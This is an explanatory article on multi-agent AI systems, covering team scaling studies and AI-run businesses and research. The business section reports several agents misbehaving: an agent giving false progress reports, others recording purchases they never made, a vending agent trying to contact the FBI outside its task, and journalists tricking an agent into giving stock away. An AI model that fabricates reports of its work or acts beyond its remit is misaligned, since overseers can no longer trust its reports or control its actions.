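The team's big advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and a bit more than half as long as the separate attempts. A proof took the team 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 minutes for the single agent thinking longer. A single agent has to write its tokens one after another, while only a quarter to a half of the team's tokens were on the longest chain of work that had to be done in order. Separate attempts also run in parallel, but each agent does the whole job, and the selector can't start until the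 slowest one has finished.

Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from assumed fixed reading and writing speeds, rather than measuring them, so that busy servers wouldn't distort the comparison. The single agent may also have been at a disadvantage, because its training hadn't included being told to continue after it tried to submit. The results are still reasonable evidence that the main benefit of teams of this size is speed.

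Even that depends on having enough time to get started. In a separate test on research questions, the team did worse than a single agent when both had three minutes for research, because hiring and planning took up part of the team's time. The team did better when both had five minutes or more.

The results for models that weren't trained to work in the organisation may be the best evidence for Epoch AI's forecast. When the researchers put two other models into the same organisation, both did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks than they did alone in the same software. One lost 2.7 points on average and the other 5.2. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the models might simply have found unfamiliar tools hard to use. But a developer who gives an off-the-shelf model a message board and subordinate agents could easily get worse results than with one agent.

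### Ten thousand agents and a tenth of the credit

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. In an interview with Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026), Brown said that using many agents allows more thinking without waiting for one model to do it all in sequence. He considers a team less efficient than a single agent because no member has all the context.

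He also credited the result mainly to a very powerful model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. Multi-agent work is his own field, so he had no obvious reason to play down its contribution.

Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second. At that speed, one agent would need about 100 years to write the team's 130 billion tokens. It would probably need less time to reach the answer, since it wouldn't have to send messages or repeat other agents' work. Brown doesn't know whether a much smaller team would have done nearly as well. So he may be right that the model supplied nearly all of the ability, even if the answer would have taken decades without the team.

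### What organisation charts are good for

Conversations take time, a problem that human organisations have had to solve and that AI agents share. In a team of nine, 36 pairs talk if everyone talks to everyone, but only eight do if eight members report to the ninth.

In a simple model by Zarov and colleagues, each line of communication takes a share c of an agent's time, so a fully connected team of n agents spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination, and a team arranged as a reporting tree spends 2c(n − 1)/n. Their teams of two spent 12% of their working time coordinating. With c at 12%, a fully connected team of nine would spend 96% of its time coordinating, and a tree about 21%. Their teams of nine actually spent 30%, much closer to the figure for a tree.

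The agents also moved towards hierarchy during training. In software-building tasks, CEOs hired more lead engineers, whose share of all hires rose from about 1% to 11%. Nobody instructed the model to do this, but it had already been trained on plenty of text about companies, so the change wasn't quite an independent rediscovery of management.

A chart would misrepresent what these lead engineers did, though, because they mostly wrote code. Managers in the economist Roy Radner's theory of hierarchies, by contrast, lighten the load on the level above by summarising what their subordinates do. The lead engineers spent 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other helpers, and made twice as many calls that directly produced something. Other helpers kept up by reading the lead's record, which they did 15 times as often as they read any other colleague's. The CEO also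 followed the project largely by reading the lead's record.

Zarov and colleagues compare this with a "surgical team", an older proposal for organising programmers in which one person does the central work and the others assist. Early in training, 71% of the opening plans for building software split the program into components for different agents. By the end, 36% did, and the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers had risen from 22% to 49%. Training had moved the teams some way towards Cognition's advice, since they kept their helpers but more often put one agent in charge of the code.

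Job titles also work differently in a team of AI agents than in a company, because copies of one model all know the same things. Calling one copy an accountant, another a lawyer and a third an economist doesn't add any expertise. A title can still be useful if it directs an agent's attention or determines which files it reads.

Companies also avoid paying for the same work twice, so they wouldn't hire eight lawyers to draft the same contract and then discard seven drafts. But giving several agents the same task and keeping one result can be sensible, as the results on obscure facts show. Someone who designs a team of agents from an organisation chart is unlikely to think of this.

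A chart also leaves out the rules and incentives that get people to cooperate. Zarov and colleagues had their trained agents play a game in which each could keep its money or pay some into a pot that benefited everyone. Halfway through training, agents contributed 81% of their money on average, but this later fell to 31% and recovered only to about half. When agents could punish each other for not contributing, they paid in 94 to 97% at every stage of training. So training on a shared reward didn't make them contribute reliably outside the team setting, which matters if agents from different companies are going to work together.

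## How much more can many agents do than one?

A claim that a team of AI agents beats a single agent can mean three different things. Suppose four agents each spend an hour on the cargo-bike report. A developer could compare their report with one that a single agent writes in four hours. Both sides then use about the same amount of computation, so this *equal-compute comparison* tests whether teamwork is a good use of it. The developer could instead give the single agent only one hour. The team then has the same deadline but four times the resources, so we would expect it to win. Finally, the developer might want to know whether a single agent would ever write such a good report, however long it had.

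The answers can easily differ. Someone who needs the report by lunch may pay for a team of agents, even if one agent could finish it more cheaply by the evening.

### One budget, five arrangements

According to Google Research, developers often assume that adding specialised agents will consistently improve results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing teams with single agents across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, keeping prompts, tools and computation constant. Earlier studies had often varied these, so nobody could tell which of them caused a difference in the results.

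The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none is newer than 2025. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering financial analysis, web research, planning in a game and office work. All of them take many steps, and an agent has to react to what it finds along the way. Many earlier successes of agent teams were on questions that a model answers in a single step, where a vote can correct mistakes before they do any damage.

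A single agent was compared with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. A *centralised* team had an orchestrator, members of a *decentralised* team talked to one another directly, and a *hybrid* team had both an orchestrator and direct communication between members.

| Task | Arrangement | Change compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
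| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.9% |
| Web research | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Web research | Centralised | +0.2% |
| Game planning | All four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.9% would take a score of 30% to about 54%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can look at a firm's revenue while another looks at its debts. In the planning game, each step limits what the agents can do later, so they have to keep one another informed, and their messages use tokens from the same budget as their thinking. Teams also struggled with tasks that needed many tools. Kim and colleagues think each agent's share of the budget was too small to use the tools properly.

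The study has only one benchmark for each kind of task, though, so the loss of 39–70% comes from a single planning game. It fits the common-sense view that sequential work is hard to share, but a different sequential task could give a much smaller loss. Averaged over all four benchmarks, even the best kind of team differed only modestly from a single agent running an equally capable model. For instance, it did 8.7% better in one case and 4.6% worse in another.

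Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already got more than about 45% right. This is partly because an agent that scores 30% could more than triple its score, while one that scores 90% can improve by a ninth at most, and the team has the overhead of coordination in both cases. The 45% threshold is an estimate from four benchmarks and one generation of models, so it may be different for other tasks and models.

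The study's most quoted result is probably that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while centralised teams still amplified them 4.4 times. These figures make more sense as a measure of how mistakes spread than as a ratio of failure rates, because an agent that already fails 10% of the time can't fail 17 times as often. In an independent team, one agent's mistake goes straight into the final answer, while in a centralised team an orchestrator has a chance to catch it first.

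The researchers also built a statistical model to predict how well a given arrangement would do on a given task. On held-out data, it explained about half of the variation in performance and picked the best arrangement 87% of the time, so it is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting a score.

### What are a hundred agents worth?

*Swarm scaling*, a September 2026 LessWrong post by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how many agents a developer should use once they have found a suitable arrangement. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) summarises his early results as a *scaling exponent* γ between 0.48 and 0.68, where output grows as (number of agents)^γ. Because γ is below 1, each added agent contributes less than the one before, and doubling the number of agents less than doubles the output.

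| Agents | Output if γ = 0.48 | Output if γ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 525 |

A team of 100 would therefore produce about 9 to 23 times as much as one agent, and doubling a team's output would take roughly three to four times as many agents. The bottom rows depend on the exponent staying the same in very large teams, which it may not.

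These exponents would give eight agents between 2.7 and 4.1 times the output of one. Ringelmann found a similar ratio in men pulling a rope, where eight pulled 3.9 times as hard as one. The similarity means little, since the causes are presumably different, but AI teams of this sort seem to lose output per member, as human groups ordinarily do.

"Output" here can't simply mean a benchmark score, because an agent that scores 20% can't improve 23-fold. Imas and colleagues also claim that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, which suggests a better reading. They cite Ord and a June 2026 paper by Bertalanič and Fortuna, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, for this finding.

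Suppose each doubling of one agent's thinking time adds four points to its score, and each doubling of the number of agents adds two. Getting the same gain by adding agents then takes twice as many doublings, so 100 agents score the same as one agent that thinks 10 times as long, because 100 is 10 squared. In general, if doubling the number of agents adds γ times as many points as doubling the thinking time, N agents score the same as one agent that thinks N^γ times as long. An exponent near one half and "roughly half the gain" would then describe the same result.

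On this reading, a team of 100 agents can do in one hour what takes a single agent ten hours, at ten times the cost. With equal compute, the team does less than the single agent. But many people would pay ten times as much to have an answer today instead of next week, and Imas and colleagues warn that the exponents probably understate the economic value of teams because they leave out speed.

Adding agents might also become competitive on very long jobs, where a single agent would have to think for many millions of tokens. In a forum comment, Ord points out that the usual curves for longer reasoning stop before the model's context window is full (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example). Once the window is full, the model has to compress its earlier thinking, and he guesses that further thinking would then help somewhat less.

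He also gives a reason the advantage might not be large. Ten agents with 900,000 tokens of thought each can't read all of one another's work without overfilling their context windows, so they have to exchange summaries. That may not be very different from one agent reading a summary of its own first million tokens. The single agent at least knows what it was trying to do when it wrote the summary, although it can lose that knowledge when it compresses the rest of its context.

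A power law may also be the wrong shape. Zarov and colleagues fitted power laws to their agent organisations, borrowing the method from research on how cities change as they grow. Code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public messages grew faster. If that continued, a large enough organisation would spend most of its effort on messages. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older system, MacNet, whose performance followed a logistic curve as it grew. A logistic curve rises steeply for a while and then levels off, whereas a power law with a positive exponent keeps rising. The two can look much alike over the sizes tested so far but give very different forecasts for a million agents.

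### A thousand agents and a six-hour deadline

The largest trial with a fixed deadline comes from Microsoft Research. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents six hours, without internet access, to rebuild existing programs from scratch and pass the original programs' tests. The trial used the five hardest of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, the benchmark Dahal and colleagues used for their controller. One was to rebuild pandoc, which converts documents between formats. Every agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

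Agensh has no orchestrator, because the researchers thought that one agent could never manage so many workers. Each agent looks at the state of the project, announces which piece it will work on, builds and tests that piece, merges it into the common code, and starts again. Agents also record what they learn, including which approaches failed.

| Agents | Agent-hours | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
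|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 48 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 192 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 768 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 6,144 | | 55.1% |

The scores kept rising up to 1,024 agents, which is impressive, since a thousand programmers editing the same code would probably get in each other's way. But the gains were small for the number of agents added. Going from one agent to 128 raised the average by 9.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each doubling of the team. On pandoc, each doubling added about 2.4 points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

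The trial gives some idea of how much time a team saves, but not of whether teamwork was a good use of 768 agent-hours, because no single agent ran for nearly that long. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, and eight agents had done so by the 90-minute check. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours. So 16 times as many agents were about three times as fast, whereas Ord's exponents would suggest about four to seven times. The measured ratio is only rough, because the checks were half an hour apart, and the last part of a program may be harder to divide among agents than the first.

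The larger teams also developed ways of working that were not in their instructions, which were the same for every agent apart from its ID. With eight agents, some agreed on how their modules would connect and then wrote them separately. With 32, several agents approved a change to the PHP language, another found a case where it failed, and the first group withdrew their approval until the author had fixed it. With 128, agents began to choose reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024, some specialised in merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work would contact several of these integrators, give the job to the first to answer, and cancel the other requests.

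This is good evidence that current models can organise themselves on a large scale without a boss, but weaker evidence that these habits raised the scores, because the number of agents and the way they cooperated changed together.

### Why ten teams of ten beat one team of a hundred

Agents that share a project can copy one another's good ideas, but they can also all get stuck on the same mediocre one. Wang and colleagues therefore compared three ways to organize up to 100 agents: all working alone, all in one big team, or in small teams that had no contact with one another. In each case, a program scored every attempt and kept the best.

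The tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, finding the source of groundwater pollution, and writing a machine-checkable version of a difficult mathematical proof. Every agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, for 12 hours. Team members could read and post on a shared forum, but they had no roles and no manager. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

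Statistics explains why a medium size can do best. If the attempts are independent and their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score from N attempts is μ + σa, where a depends only on N. The value of a is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. For large N, it is roughly √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. Going from ten attempts to 100 therefore raises the expected best score by only about one standard deviation.

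One task was to classify the nodes of a network. The table shows the formula's predictions for 100 agents on this task, using the averages that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Arrangement | Average attempt | Standard deviation | Expected best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 |

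The separate agents have ten times as many chances to get lucky, but the teams start from a much higher average. The formula predicts a 13% advantage for the teams on this task, and the measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from luck and would need a much higher average than a small team to compensate. But on the four tasks with very big teams, the score fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. On two of those tasks, one team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately.

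Wang and colleagues blame this on agents copying one another. In one run, when an agent found a better solution, six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. Agents also agreed with one another more than three times as often as they disagreed. Copying helps a small team build on a good idea quickly, but in a team of 100 it leaves nearly everyone working on the same idea. The Agensh agents had less of this problem, probably because they were writing a large program with many separate pieces, whereas a competition for the single best solution gives every agent the same job.

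The researchers report that teams of ten did 27% better on average than separate agents, but much of that comes from the mathematical proof, where the score nearly tripled. The median gain over the 12 tasks was about 13%. They ran only 10 or 11 teams per task, so the "best of ten teams" result comes from practically one set of runs. There is even less evidence against very big teams, with one to five runs per size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have avoided some of the decline.

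### A longer session or a better model?

A developer with a larger budget can run more agents or run one agent for longer. Wang and colleagues compared these options on the network task. Doubling a single agent's session from six hours to 12 raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours use the same amount of computation, and they averaged 5.4 points more than one six-hour agent. Extra agents helped more than extra time here, contrary to the claim that they bring half the gain of longer thinking.

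The most likely explanation is that Wang's agents had already run out of ideas. Extra thinking helps an agent a lot at the start, but much less after it has spent six hours improving the same solution. A new agent may try a different approach. This agrees with Ord's guess about very long reasoning, but the evidence comes from only one task, and the agents had a program that could score each attempt.

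A stronger model is often a better buy than more agents, but not always. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On eight tasks, Wang and colleagues compared five GPT-5.6 Sol agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, and each side won four. GPT-5.6 Sol scored consistently high across runs, so buying more runs helped little. The Qwen teams' scores varied more, so several tries had a better chance of producing an exceptional one.

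### Could one agent get there eventually?

The answer depends partly on what counts as one agent. A single agent can make 100 attempts one after another, starting fresh each time, and keep the best. That is the same as 100 separate agents working at once, only much slower. A single agent could also play each member of a team in turn, reading the notes the previous member left. So if the members are copies of one model and exchange everything in writing, one agent could in principle do whatever the team does, given enough time and somewhere to store the notes.

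Some tasks rule this out by giving each agent different information. *s³* (2026) distinguishes searches that agents can simply run in parallel from tasks in which each agent privately holds a fact that the others need. In those tasks, adding agents that work independently can't replace communication, because at least one agent has to collect all the facts. Collecting them gets harder as the group grows. In a group of four, there are eight possible combinations of the other agents that an agent may have heard from. In a group of sixteen, there are 32,768. The experimenters trained with four agents and tested with up to sixteen, so an agent had to learn a general rule like "wait until everyone has reported".

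But these private facts don't make the group smarter than one agent that has all of them. If a firm's sales and factory agents know different things, its owner may do better to give one agent both sets of files, unless there is too much for one agent to read or a good reason to keep the files separate.

The strongest evidence of a team doing something its members couldn't do alone is probably the mathematical proof in the trial by Wang and colleagues. Teams of ten scored 23.2 out of 100 on average, while the best of 100 separate agents, each given 12 hours, scored 19.0. However, one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol did better than one of these teams, so the result isn't beyond every single agent.

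Nobody has compared many agents with one on the biggest result so far. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI never gave the Navier–Stokes problem to a single agent. Its researchers also decided which version of the problem each group of agents would work on, moved agents between problems, and carried insights from one group to another, so the groups did not fully manage themselves. A fair test with one agent might have taken decades, but one with 100 or 1,000 agents would have been feasible and very informative.

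### Why the trials disagree

An orchestrator greatly improved financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study, but when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that assigned all the work, their teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks shown. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while an average team without a manager scored 76.5.

The difference probably comes from how agents learn about their mistakes. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, a program immediately scored each agent's latest solution. This left few errors for a manager to catch, while the workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. An analyst who misreads a balance sheet gets no such score, so an orchestrator's review helps much more.

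Results also depend on each agent's budget. Kim and Gu's team divided a fixed number of tokens among the agents, so each had fewer than the single agent they were compared with. In the parallel-teams trial, every agent had 12 hours, as did the agents they were compared with. Splitting a budget hurts if one agent could use all of it well, but it can help if that agent would stop making progress before using it up. Epoch AI expects the benefits of parallel work to become "too large to ignore" as tasks get longer. That is plausible for speed, and perhaps also for quality if single agents stop making progress more often on longer tasks.

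If a single agent already does well on a task, a team has little to add, which explains much of the 45% threshold. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained little on tasks that were easy for the new model but still gained a lot on hard ones. So as models improve, teams should look less useful on any fixed benchmark, even if they help just as much on tasks that are still hard. But newer models are also better at working in teams, partly because some developers now train them for it, so the losses that Kim and Gu's team measured in 2025 may well be smaller today.

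OpenAI already offers a setting for GPT-5.6 that runs several agents in parallel "to finish complex tasks faster". The company describes this as its highest-capability setting but emphasizes its speed. Most of the strongest evidence for teams of agents also concerns speed.

For tasks with a reliable score, a developer can find out fairly cheaply whether teams are worth the money. The developer can run single agents and small teams a few times each, measure the average and spread of their scores, and use the formula for the best of N attempts to predict which will do better with a larger budget. This prediction would have been right on nine of the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues tried. On the other three, it would have been wrong that the separate agents would do better. Where no program can score the result, the developer also has to pay for a way to tell which team's work is best.

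## Have AI agents managed to run a company or a research project?

Most of the trials so far gave agents a clear task and a score. But someone who runs a shop has to decide for themselves what needs doing, and may not find out for months that a decision was bad. Several companies and researchers have now given AI agents a whole job of this kind. The agents did best when the job came with its own tests, and much worse when they had to work out what customers or other researchers would value.

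### A shop in the office

The startup Andon Labs first tested agents in a simulation called Vending-Bench, published in February 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it finished with $844. But the model's runs varied a lot. In one, it gave up on the business, found that the fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

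Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the same thing with a real shop, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and how to answer customers' messages. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

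The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost because it quoted prices without research. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

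For the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5), better tools and two other agents to work with. One was a CEO agent that set sales targets and approved financial decisions. The other designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London. People still approved purchases, delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers.

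The CEO contributed little. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Some nights, the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. The merchandise agent was more useful, probably because it had a clearly separate job.

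One of the most effective changes was requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A single agent could follow the same rule, so the better results are weak evidence for using teams. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and its employees were getting tired of haggling, so it is hard to say what helped most.

The second copy of the model wasn't a reliable check on the first, either. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the system. They talked it into giving its stock away, and it finished more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

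The latest account of the vending business is more positive, but it comes from Andon Labs, the company that supplies the agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes its co-founder Lukas Petersson, who said at a conference in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better. He gave no figures. Before the conference, about 25 journalists from Fortune had asked another of the company's agents, Vendo, to buy supplies for the attendees. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases that it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson admitted that it does well with one task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

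### Progress that never happened

False records like Vendo's do more damage when agents rely on them later. The journalist Evan Ratliff ran into this in 2025 at HurumoAI, a startup where he was the only human founder and all the employees were AI agents. As he described in Wired that November, he built them on Lindy, a commercial platform, and gave them job titles, email and Slack accounts, and synthetic voices for phone calls. Each agent's memory was a document to which the software added a summary of whatever the agent did.

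The agent serving as chief technology officer once phoned Ratliff with a progress report. It said that user testing had finished on Friday and that the app's performance on phones was up 40%. There had been no user testing, and there was no development team.

A language model asked for a progress report will tend to produce one, because that is what normally follows such a request. At HurumoAI, a summary of the call then went into the agent's memory, including the false claim that the tests were complete. From then on, the agent repeated the claim because it read its notes correctly and nothing in them showed that the claim was false.

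The agents also had trouble knowing when to work. They did nothing until someone prompted them, but when Ratliff joked about a company trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages about it and used up the $30 of credit he had paid for. A Stanford student, Maty Bohacek, wrote software that let Ratliff hold meetings with a fixed number of turns. With this help, the company had a working prototype online after about three months, a web app that wastes time on the internet on its users' behalf and sends them a summary.

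HurumoAI used models from 2025, but Vendo was still making false records in 2026. A developer could reduce the problem by storing in an agent's memory only events that other software has confirmed, such as a payment or a passed test. This would work for Vendo's orders, but it would help less with a claim like "the marketing plan is nearly ready", which no other software can confirm.

### Two businesses that journalists could visit

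In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Journalists have followed both, and the shop shows its sales on screens, so the public knows more about their finances than about those of the vending machines. The table takes the shop's figures from etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which draws on German press reports, and the café's from AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026).

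| | Shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Gemini for speech | Gemini at first |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | a little over $21,000 |
| Period | first five months | mid-April to May |
| Sales | about $20,000 | over $5,700 |
| Money left | a little over $60,000 | under $5,000 |

Much of the café's early spending went on one-off setup costs. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that business was still poor in November. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days the AI bill was at least as large as the takings. The AI bill over five months was about $20,000, which the café's sales would barely have covered even if the goods, wages and rent had been free.

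These figures don't show that a person would have done better, because new shops often lose money in their first year and nobody opened a similar shop with a human manager and the same budget. The agents also did a surprising amount of the work. Luna interviewed and hired staff by phone, found painters and a builder, and now orders goods, sets prices and plans shifts. Mona arranged the café's electricity, internet and food permits, and advertised for baristas. According to Lichtenberg, the café has passed a Swedish labour inspection.

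People still do more than you might expect in a shop "run by AI". Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, legally employs its staff and guarantees their pay. It has also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. The staff serve customers and restock the shelves. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. But he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

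Some of the mistakes were careless. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. It also failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes used.

Other mistakes are more worrying because each step looks sensible. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a second-hand account on a Vietnamese news site, the café was throwing away unsold pastries in the summer, so Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food. This solved the waste problem, but customers who came in for lunch left again. By then, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

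Luna also charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder of Andon Labs, has said Luna can do each of the basic tasks but may be missing something more strategic. This is a problem for the argument in steps, because an agent that can buy stock, set prices and plan shifts still won't run a good shop if nobody wants what it sells.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

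The most impressive result is in software. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, used AI agents to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised about 50 automated workflows, which ran in parallel and converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 34 a minute around the clock. No engineer can read code that fast, so people have to rely mostly on automatic checks to judge the result.

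A translation of this kind is close to the ideal job for an AI collective, because the old program was already divided into files and functions, and its code specified what each one takes in and returns. Two agents could translate different files without agreeing on how the pieces should fit together. If an instruction was unclear, an agent could check what the old code did. The programmers who wrote Bun had in effect already split the work, as de Prony's mathematicians did for his calculators.

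The work was also unusually easy to check. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, rejects code whose parts don't fit together and catches many mistakes in how the code uses memory. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages Bun runs, so the same tests work whichever language Bun itself is written in. For cases the tests don't cover, a developer can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results.

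The Agensh teams had tests but not the original code, and on average they passed less than a third of the tests. The comparison is rough because they had little time and their tasks were hard, but the difference is large enough to suggest that having the original code matters a lot.

The number of lines is a poor measure of how much of a software company's work the agents did. They didn't have to decide what Bun should do, which features its users need or which old mistakes to keep because other programs depend on them. Code that passes the tests may still be hard for people to maintain. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so this example doesn't come from an outside customer.

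### A tournament of hypotheses

Scientific research usually lacks both a finished example to copy and a quick test, so Google's AI co-scientist has a model judge the ideas. Google introduced the system, which is built on Gemini 2.0, in February 2025. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then propose hypotheses, and others criticise them, group similar ones, or combine and improve the best. A supervisor agent assigns the work.

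The system chooses between hypotheses through a tournament. A model compares two at a time and picks the better one, and the leading hypotheses go through a simulated debate first. The system scores them with Elo ratings, as in chess, and each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance. A winner gains more points when its win was unexpected. With 100 hypotheses there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the ratings let the system concentrate on the close and important ones instead of comparing them all.

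A high rating means that the model tends to prefer a hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is true. Google found that higher-rated answers to hard science questions with known answers were more often correct. That is encouraging, but a new hypothesis has no known answer to check it against, and the judge may share the mistakes of the agents that proposed it.

Laboratory results are better evidence. Some of the existing drugs that the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited leukaemia cells in the lab, though this doesn't show that they would help patients. In the best-known case, researchers at Imperial College London asked how certain genetic parasites spread between species of bacteria. In two days, the system suggested that the parasites use the tails of different viruses. The researchers had discovered this over several years but had not yet published it. New Scientist later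 pointed out that the system had received the team's 2023 paper, which described the parasites stealing virus tails. The system still had to connect the information, but it started with more of the answer than the first reports suggested.

In all of these cases, scientists chose the goal, decided which suggestions to test, and ran the experiments. The co-scientist carried out one stage of a research project, and the experiments don't show how many of its other highly rated ideas would have failed.

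### Research without the researchers

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more of the job in a July study called *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't copy the answers. They did all the engineering and wrote their own papers, but the original authors reviewed these and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, so the problem wasn't specific to one company's model.

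The judges had spent months on the same questions and knew what a good answer could look like, so they were well qualified but probably also hard to please. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives. If its decisions were independent, two typical submissions by human researchers would both be rejected about 56% of the time (0.75²), so two rejections don't show that agents are worse than the average researcher. But the study does distinguish the ability to carry out experiments from the ability to produce good research, because the agents could do the experiments but didn't produce research that experts in the field found good enough.

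In its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise work that counts as "led" by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the raters were closely related to the model being rated, and the company has an interest in its product looking capable.

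Even if the estimate is right, it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster or better the research becomes. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, or be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work that Claude leads.

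The index is consistent with the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Much of the work at an AI company is writing code, running experiments and finding out why they crashed, and the agents in the study did all of that. An index that counts such work can rise a lot before agents get any better at choosing what to investigate.

### Which failures are going away?

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read through records of failed runs by teams of agents, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They identified 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups:

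- *Specification failures* come from the instructions or the design of the system. For example, an agent ignores its role, loses track of earlier messages or doesn't know when to stop.
- *Misalignment between agents* covers failures to work together, as when one agent withholds information that another needs or ignores what a colleague has told it.
- *Weak checking* includes stopping too early and approving bad work. In one case, ChatDev produced a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

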